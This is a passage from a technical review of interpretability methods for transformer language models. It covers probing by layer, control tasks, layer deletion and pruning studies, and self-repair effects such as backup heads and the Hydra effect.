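The curve also depends on where inside a layer the probe reads. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) trained more than 54,000 probes on nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, using 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. In Llama3 8B, average accuracy was 59.9% on the stream after the last layer, 61.3% on the stream at 60% of the depth, and 62.3% on the output of the normalization step before the MLP at that same depth. Across the nine models, probes on this normalized output were on average 2.4 points more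 accurate than probes on the final stream. Normalization only rescales what is already in the stream, so its gain over the stream at the same depth probably comes from making information easier for the probe to use. A rise of similar size from one layer to the next could have the same cause.

### From "readable here" to "computed here"

A linear classifier can tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. This shows that information about truth is present at layer 12, but not that the model produced it at about that depth or that later layers use it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a common inference that goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that the model determines a statement's truth in its early to middle layers.

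In the invented circuit, "German" stays readable after layer 8 even though later layers add nothing to it, so the probe's accuracy curve is flat. The curve would look much the same if each later layer added a little more "German", because a probe that already succeeds has no room to improve.

The rising part is ambiguous too, because a probe can itself compute part of what it decodes. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, the score for people was already above 0.4 at the embedding, before any layer had run. First names indicate gender and surnames hint at a country, and a linear map can learn these patterns from the training examples. This may also explain some of the success at layer 5 or 10. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) likewise attributes the high accuracy of its earliest probes to cues in the wording.

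A failure to decode is just as hard to interpret. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compared three measures of syntactic knowledge in Llama-3.2-1B. The model answered correctly 57% of the time, a readout through its own output matrix reached 69%, and a trained probe reached 81%. A researcher using only the output-matrix readout would have missed information that was in the activations. In Gemma-4 E4B, the readout and the probe both reached 60%, so the gap between them varies from model to model.

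### Control tasks

How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe? Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task with meaningless labels. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept in every sentence. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorized them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

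selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on real tags but made the probe much better at memorizing random ones.

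The control also changed the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorize. If so, the layer where a property is easiest to decode may not be the one that represents it best.

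*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. A similar objection applies to probes for facts. If a probe never sees the test entities in training, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' design, it can't memorize random labels for them, so it would score at chance on the control task at every layer. High selectivity would then not show whether the probe was guessing "German" from a German-sounding name. Comparing each layer with the embedding addresses that problem more directly.

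Other controls target a particular shortcut. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trained an identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never derailed. The probe still reached an accuracy of 0.72, because the prompts that caused derailing in the larger model were more ambiguous. That leaves 14 points of the larger model's accuracy that prompt ambiguity does not explain, or somewhat less if the larger model encodes prompts in more detail. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would help a model answer directly. Activations from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing position. To control for this, the paper trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between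 position and label. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

### Interventions on what a probe reads

Controls show whether information is in the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

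They then removed groups of 16 features from the stream. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 features from both lists flipped 27%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped fewer answers. An accurate probe can therefore rely largely on features that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

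The tuned lens does better on a comparable test. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one from the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is partly expected, because the lens learns to imitate the model's output, while a probe learns to match labels.

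The layer where probes decode information best can also differ from the layer where the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Someone who used probe accuracy to decide which layer to edit would therefore have picked one where changing these activations had no effect.

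Even when the results of a probe and an intervention are consistent, the probe may locate a computation much less precisely. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined one direction in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. Intervening along this direction had the largest effect at layer 5, where a probe along the same direction was 100% accurate. But the probe was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so the probe alone would have narrowed the location only to the first half of the model.

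### Dating the arrival of information

A decoding curve does give an upper limit on the depth at which information reaches a token. If a probe for native language first succeeds at layer 16, and does clearly better there than at the embedding, the information reached that token by layer 16 in a form the probe can read. It may have arrived earlier in another form, and the limit can be very loose. Hochman and colleagues could freeze the name's vector at about layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, on average, while Ravfogel and colleagues' probes for facts about people did best at layer 28 of the same model.

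The limit also applies to reading a single token position. In the invented circuit, a probe at the last token finds "German" only from layer 20, while a probe at "Merkel" finds it from layer 8. nostalgebraist saw a real case in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the logit lens at the preceding token ranked it low until the very last layers, even though the word had already appeared in the text.

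For individual facts, the choice of decoder can matter as much as the layer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) used three decoders to look for questions that models answered wrongly even though the right answer was readable inside them. The decoders gave similar rates of such questions, but many of the questions they identified were different. Someone checking whether a person's address is still readable would need to try several decoders, and even if all of them failed, that wouldn't prove the address was gone.

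The unused copy of "German" at layer 14 can be detected only when an experimenter removes layer 8's output, so no decoder can find it in an ordinary run.

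## Removal experiments: deleting, skipping and swapping layers

Decoders show what is in the residual stream. Researchers test whether the model needs a particular layer by removing it. Residual connections make this easy, because without the layer's contribution the stream passes to the next layer unchanged. If each fact were stored in a single layer, every deletion should erase some facts and leave the rest intact. However, most removal experiments measure only the damaged model's average performance.

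### Deleting single layers

In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted parts of two trained image classifiers. One was a residual network of 54 blocks, each a small group of layers with its own skip connection. The other was a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network had not been trained to handle missing blocks, yet deleting one made no noticeable difference, apart from modest damage at the few blocks that shrink the image.

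Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by the number of paths, since deleting a layer from a VGG network breaks its only path. When they deleted more blocks at random, or shuffled their order, the error rate rose gradually, and it was still only around 20% with ten blocks deleted. But these classifiers sorted pictures into ten categories, so the experiment could hardly reveal a block that mattered for only a few inputs.

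Belrose and colleagues repeated the single deletions in Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

### Deleting many layers

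Engineers prune models by deleting layers so that the models take less compute to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used pruning to study where models store knowledge. To remove n layers, they found the n consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, measured by the angle between the vectors entering and leaving the block. They deleted that block and then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

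Gromov and colleagues tested the pruned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores stayed roughly flat until they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Simply deleting the deepest layers, except the last, worked almost as well after fine-tuning, but very badly without it. They conclude that the fine-tuning repaired the mismatch at the cut and did not teach the models new knowledge.

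Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, reached a similar result without healing. They ranked layers by a score called Block Influence:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output

After they deleted the nine lowest-scoring of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%.

A layer can have a low score and still contribute a lot to the answer. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 2, Block Influence is 0.106. If it has length 10, the same addition scores 0.005, about twenty times lower. Yet both additions enter the final sum at full size and can have the same direct effect on a logit. Men and colleagues note that the stream grows with depth, which raises the similarity in later layers.

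The last layer is an exception in most of these models. In Llama2-7B, deleting it raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its MLP had nearly the same effect (12.4), while deleting only its attention had almost none (7.7). Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the output step that converts the stream into token scores.

### What the scores miss

The Llama2-7B that kept its MMLU score fell from 19.4 to 0.67 on XSum, a test of writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. In a compressed version of the same model, deleting nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but left MMLU at about 43%. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by scoring the right option above three others, even when its predictions over the full vocabulary have become much worse.

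Gromov and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers from Llama-2-70B. They suggested that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper layers handle reasoning. Answer length alone didn't seem to explain the drop, since MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

Later work also found that deleting layers damages reasoning, but did not find such a tidy division by depth. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some deletions sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding, but the critical layers differed between models and tasks. To test arithmetic separately from long-form writing, they asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked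 only the first token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting layers near the middle substantially reduced accuracy on 200 such questions, so the model had lost some ability to calculate, apart from any trouble writing several steps.

Fine-tuning did not fully repair this. Shrestha and colleagues trained pruned models on GSM8K solutions that the intact models had written. The pruned Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. The pruned Qwen's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes another way long reasoning can break down. After losing one or two layers, models often fell into loops. In one case, a model found the right candidate answer and then repeatedly rechecked options it had already ruled out.

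Which layers look dispensable also depends on the test. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose seven or nine layers to delete from each of three 8-billion-parameter models. The chosen layers clustered in the middle and later parts of the models when the goal was to minimize perplexity on web text, but were more scattered when it was to preserve the model's preference for correct answers on commonsense questions.

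The two criteria produced very different models. When Kim and colleagues used the simplest search to remove seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B, its average perplexity rose from 10 to 21 if they chose the layers by perplexity, and to 166 if they chose them by the commonsense questions. Yet the model with a perplexity of 166 still averaged 62% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 76% before pruning. Whether a layer is redundant therefore depends on the task. Kim and colleagues changed the text and the scoring rule together, so they can't say which of the two mattered more.

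Deleting a layer can raise perplexity only slightly and still cause a large loss of accuracy on some tasks. When Garcia deleted layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by only 2.5%. The model kept about 96% of its accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks but only 75% of its accuracy on LAMBADA, which requires the exact last word of a passage.

The loss of rare facts is even easier to miss. Suppose a fact matters at one token in a million, and a deletion adds 10 to the loss at that token, making the right answer about 22,000 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.00001 and perplexity by 0.001%. A perplexity increase of 2.5% could therefore include the complete loss of about 2,500 such facts. None of these pruning studies tested rare facts separately, so we can't tell from their results whether a layer that seems dispensable is the only place where some rare facts are stored.

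### How later layers respond to a skipped layer

Csordás and colleagues measured what a missing layer does to the computation after it. The small updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, which grow again only in the last few layers, are weak evidence for the same reason as low Block Influence scores. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers and recorded how much each later layer's output changed:

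relative change = ‖normal output − output after the skip‖ / ‖normal output‖

A value of 0 means the later layer added exactly the same vector as before, and 1 means the change was as large as that layer's normal output. The value for each pair of layers is the largest over all tokens in ten GSM8K problems, because some layers may matter only occasionally.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later layers' outputs much less than skipping one in the first half, but changed the model's predictions about as much. They concluded that the late layers mostly make separate adjustments to the prediction and depend little on one another's outputs.

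They then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half now made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. If the same holds for facts, a language that the model looks up at "Merkel" and then carries to the last token would have to enter the stream in the first half of the model, though one that it looks up at the last token could enter later. This is an extrapolation, because their problems were mathematical.

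Csordás and colleagues found that models didn't use deeper layers for harder problems. They calculated the average depth of the influential layers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. This average stayed the same when mathematics problems were more difficult and when questions required chaining more facts together.

The broad pattern held in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion. Qwen 3 32B, the exception, used all its layers, and its early layers contributed less than its late ones. The early layers seemed to work on each token independently, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, with one layer moving most of it. Someone who assumed that facts always move between tokens in the first half of a model would look in the wrong place here.

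*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied similar measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It found underused depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks, but describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

### Replacement, interchange, deletion and averaging

If neighbouring layers do similar work, one might be able to stand in for the other. Garcia's *No Free Swap* separates four ways to test this for two layers, A and B:

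- Replacement copies A's weights into B's position, so the model runs A twice and B never.
- Interchange swaps A and B, so both still run but in the opposite order.
- Deletion leaves one of them out.
- Averaging merges the two into a single layer whose weights are the mean of theirs.

For the first two tests, Garcia measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Replacement can do more damage in one direction than in the other, so Garcia used the worse result.

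In the replacement test on GPT-2 Medium, 98 of the 276 layer pairs had a divergence below 0.10, Garcia's threshold for similarity. The closest pairs were mostly among layers 4 to 8 (counting from 0). Garcia reports a divergence above 2.0 for every pair that included the first or last layer, but also counts the last two layers as a similar pair, which contradicts this.

Layers 4 and 5 were the most similar, with a divergence of 0.036, but they may not do the same job, because replacing a layer also has little effect if that layer contributes little to the output. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, which is an increase of 0.05 in the average loss. The two measurements used different texts and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that replacing layer 5 with layer 4 may be little better than deleting it.

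Merging layers 4 and 5 by averaging raised perplexity by 677%. A simple case shows how averaging can fail even when two layers compute exactly the same function. Suppose each MLP has two key-value pairs, but in opposite orders:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | k₁ → v₁ | k₂ → v₂ |
| Layer B | k₂ → v₂ | k₁ → v₁ |
| Average | (k₁ + k₂)/2 → (v₁ + v₂)/2 | (k₁ + k₂)/2 → (v₁ + v₂)/2 |

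If k₁ matches "Merkel" and k₂ matches "Gates", the averaged layer adds the same mixture of "German" and "English" for both names. A failed merge therefore doesn't show that the layers held different content.

Interchange and replacement can also give different results. Of 102 pairs of nearby layers in Qwen3-8B, 18 fell below the threshold for interchange and none did for replacement. Garcia used several measures to choose one layer to delete from Qwen3-8B, and most of the same measures for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the chosen layer and the resulting rise in perplexity. CKA measures how similarly two layers represent the same set of inputs.

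| Basis for the choice | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | Layer 17, +2.5% | Layer 25, +9.2% |
| Replacement | Layer 32, +11.2% | Layer 11, +9.2% |
| CKA | Layer 7, +9.6% | Not reported |
| Block Influence | Layer 17, +2.5% | Layer 2, +24.1% |
| Random choice | Layer 10, +6.6% | Layer 3, +20.2% |

In Qwen3-8B, CKA and replacement both did worse than a random choice. Garcia argues that similar representations are a poor guide to which layers are removable. But Block Influence also measures similarity, and it selected the same layer as interchange in Qwen3-8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, Block Influence did badly, while interchange and replacement tied. When Garcia deleted three layers from Llama, choices based on interchange (+40.3%) and replacement (+39.1%) were hardly better than random ones (+40.4%). So no single measure reliably identifies removable layers, and a result from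 one model may not hold in another.

### From a harmless deletion to a location

Belrose and colleagues took image networks' tolerance of layer deletion as strong evidence that adjacent layers encode similar representations. The representations may well be similar, because each layer adds only a little to a stream that already carries most of the information. But this similarity doesn't imply that the layers add the same content or store the same content in their weights.

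Suppose we change the invented circuit so that layer 8 adds 3 to the logit for "German" because it recognizes Angela Merkel, and layer 14 adds 2 because it recognizes a German-sounding surname. The next-best language has a logit of 1. Deleting either layer leaves "German" in first place, so both look redundant. But only layer 8 contains anything specific to Merkel. Without it, the model would still answer correctly for her, but it would be relying on her surname, which could lead to a wrong answer for an American with a German surname.

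Deleting both layers at once shows that the answer depends on having at least one of them. In real models, though, combined deletions are hard to interpret. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. The extra increase could arise because the layers back one another up, or because each deletion gives the remaining layers less familiar inputs, which makes them work less well.

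Severe damage from deleting a layer is also poor evidence that the layer stores facts. Deleting the first layer ruins almost every prediction, wherever the facts are stored, because all later layers depend on its output.

If a healed model still answers MMLU questions correctly after losing a third of its layers, the deleted layers weren't necessary for those answers. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether the knowledge is in the shallow or middle layers or spread throughout the model. The deleted layers may have held extra copies of it, which would matter to someone trying to erase a fact from the full model.

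Finding those copies would require checking individual facts after deleting each layer, and then after deleting several layers together. Even then, if an answer survives, another layer may have been contributing it all along, or a later layer may have started to do so only because of the deletion, as layer 14 does in the original circuit.

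## Self-repair: how later layers compensate for a removed part

The layer 14 MLP in the invented circuit adds "German" only when layer 8 hasn't already done so. Researchers call this kind of response self-repair. After an ablation, later components change their output and offset part of the damage. This is a problem for locating a computation by removal, because the measured damage depends on both what the removed part did and how the rest of the model responded.

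### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56.

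Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) did most of the final step. These "name movers" attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the last position, which raises the logit for "Mary". To check for similar heads they had missed, the researchers ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers.

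Before the ablation, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues also found two "negative" heads that lowered the logit of "Mary" in ordinary runs.

The researchers suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that still work when parts are missing.

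### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. Their model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

They first compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the drop in that answer's logit when they ablated the layer. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also break later layers that use the missing output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. To find out why, they used this procedure:

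1. Run a prompt normally and record every layer's direct effect on the top answer.
2. Run it again, replacing one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Compare the later layers' direct effects with those in the normal run.

In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention sublayers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its severed heads. The late MLPs, which lowered the leading token's logit in normal runs, lowered it less after the ablation.

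At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated sublayer's direct effect was most closely related to the compensation at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation there came from MLPs subtracting less, rather than from attention adding more.

### Measuring self-repair one head at a time

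A whole attention sublayer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token, and ablation reduces this effect to zero. If nothing compensates, the logit falls by 0.5 and self-repair is zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. If it falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, which means later components depended on the head's output and now work less well.

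Rushing and Nanda ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Since a typical head matters for only a few tokens, they also averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete.

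The amount restored varies widely around these averages, even for the same head. Later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head had contributed on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the logit would change after ablation. This rules out a simple correction, such as multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

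### Compensation from normalization

Part of the repair doesn't require any later component to respond. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the new factor S′ is smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with only the final normalization after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

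change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct token has a logit of 10, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, which means a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

Rescaling does little to preserve the correct token's lead, though. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 before the ablation, and a rival token has a logit of 9 that the head doesn't affect. Without rescaling, the ablation would reduce the lead from 1 to 0.5. With rescaling, the logits are 9.69 and 9.18, so the lead is 0.51. Measuring one logit will therefore show substantial self-repair here, while measuring the difference between two logits, as Wang and colleagues did, will show almost none.

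Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization replaces about 30% of a removed head's direct effect in many layers. The figure is rough because the raw percentages were so extreme that they capped each token's value between 0 and 100%. They note that an average of 30% could mean that normalization more than replaced the direct effect in 30% of cases. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, and normalization supplies 0.15 of that self-repair, then normalization accounts for 50% of the self-repair but replaces only 30% of the direct effect.

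### Components that stop pushing back

The late MLPs in the Hydra experiment compensated by subtracting less. For example, an early head might add 1 to a logit and a later neuron might respond to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a combined contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The measured self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component now does what the head did.

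Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. Llama-7B's final MLP has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases, the one that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Which neurons compensated most varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

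Attention heads can also counteract the predictions of earlier layers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of the negative heads in GPT-2 small does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which helps the model predict "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

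In the indirect-object sentences, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it, so the head suppresses it less when the name movers are removed. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair by attention heads in this task. Backup heads work differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, so when the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

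Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, looked for self-repair mechanisms in newer Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the core's signal, λ, from its normal value (1) through a neutral point (0) to its value for the opposite answer (−1), and measured how much each later component supported the original answer.

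A true backup that switches on only when the signal is lost would stay flat and then jump. Instead, most components roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights. For example, a counterweight with b = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in a normal run, 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, though someone who saw only the first and last values might think it had taken over the core's job.

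The experiment covers only components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so 52 out of 68 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in a whole model. It also tests only one task and reads the answer at a single token.

Layers also often counteract the layer just before them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared layer outputs in undamaged models and found that, in five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the amount of one layer's output that the next layer received made the next layer counteract it more strongly. Removing that output could instead make the next layer's output point in the same direction as the missing one, especially early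 in the model. GPT-2 lacks this pattern between neighbours but still shows self-repair, so the pattern can't be the only cause.

### Whether models learn to repair themselves

Training without dropout never removes a head, so it is unclear why training would produce backup components. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would make redundancy useful, but they didn't test this.

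A simpler explanation is that the components learned to do something useful in ordinary runs, and compensation is a side effect. Copy suppression fits this well, since it improves predictions when nothing is missing. The opposition between neighbouring layers is also learned. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it in OLMo 7B 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21%.

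Backup heads could have a similar origin. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the task is finished. This is a version of the refinement account, in which successive layers improve a shared estimate. As evidence, they report that backup heads sometimes copy names in undamaged runs on other text, and that they start copying in the indirect-object task if they receive the same residual stream that the name movers read. However, later layers don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, so this sharing may be limited to certain tasks.

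The compensation that comes from normalization is clearly a by-product, but its importance varies. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalization. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two figures are shares of different things and the interventions differed. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a "true" signal with a "false" one, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

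Self-repair could also be an accident of pushing a model into an unfamiliar state. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this for the backup heads in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. They then ranked all other heads by how much more they mattered after each removal. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time, no better than chance, when a matched set was removed. So these backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to general disturbance.

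### What to put in the removed part's place

Every ablation has to replace the removed output with something. Rushing and Nanda compared three common replacements for the output of one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

| Type | Replacement | Tokens where the scaling factor shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | 100% |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output | 98.75% |
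| Resample ablation | The head's output on other text | 90.66% |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero may be an unusual value for the component, and later components may rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. With another head in Pythia-160M, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to that logit. The head was in the last layer, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the change in normalization could have caused this.

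Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the texts used for the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and the fact that a head was copying a name, but removed the information about which name appeared twice. Averaging over the original sentences, where one name always appears twice, would have kept some of that information.

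Resample ablation replaces a component's activations with ones the model produced on other text, so it is less likely to put the model in a state that no input would produce. But the results vary with the text used, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that none of these methods removes a fixed amount of signal. If a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart, the neutral value is 5. Setting the activation to zero moves it five times as far from neutral as the false statement does, in the same direction, so the model receives a greatly exaggerated "false" signal. Replacing the activation with an average of 5 is neutral for this pair, but for a pair with activations of 6.2 and 6.0, it is eleven times as far from neutral as the false statement. Resampling would reverse the signal of a true statement if the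 new activation came from a false one, but might leave it unchanged if it came from another true one.

A control can show how much of the damage from ablation comes from disturbing the model at a sensitive place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares mean ablation with a change of the same size whose dimensions have been shuffled. In MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of sequence layer, the two did almost equal damage. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary image transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change did. The damage from removing a block can therefore depend more on where the block sits than on what it computes. Studies of facts in language models could use the same control.

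Resample ablation is probably the best default for language models, although it needs many replacement activations. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalization factor at its original value, which stops rescaling from hiding the effect of the ablation.

### What a small effect can hide

When later components compensate, ablating a part understates what it normally does. A head that adds 0.5 to a logit can appear to add only 0.2. If compensation is complete, an important part appears to have no effect.

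A backup can be even harder to spot. In the invented circuit, while layer 8 is working, removing the layer 14 MLP has no effect, and the same is true of removing an MLP that has nothing to do with Merkel. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based only on those measurements can tell them apart.

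They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known primary component, and look for effects that grow. In the invented circuit, removing layer 14 has no effect in the first test but destroys the answer once layer 8 is gone. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, but removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. In all eight other models they tried, adding the heads this method found to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads.

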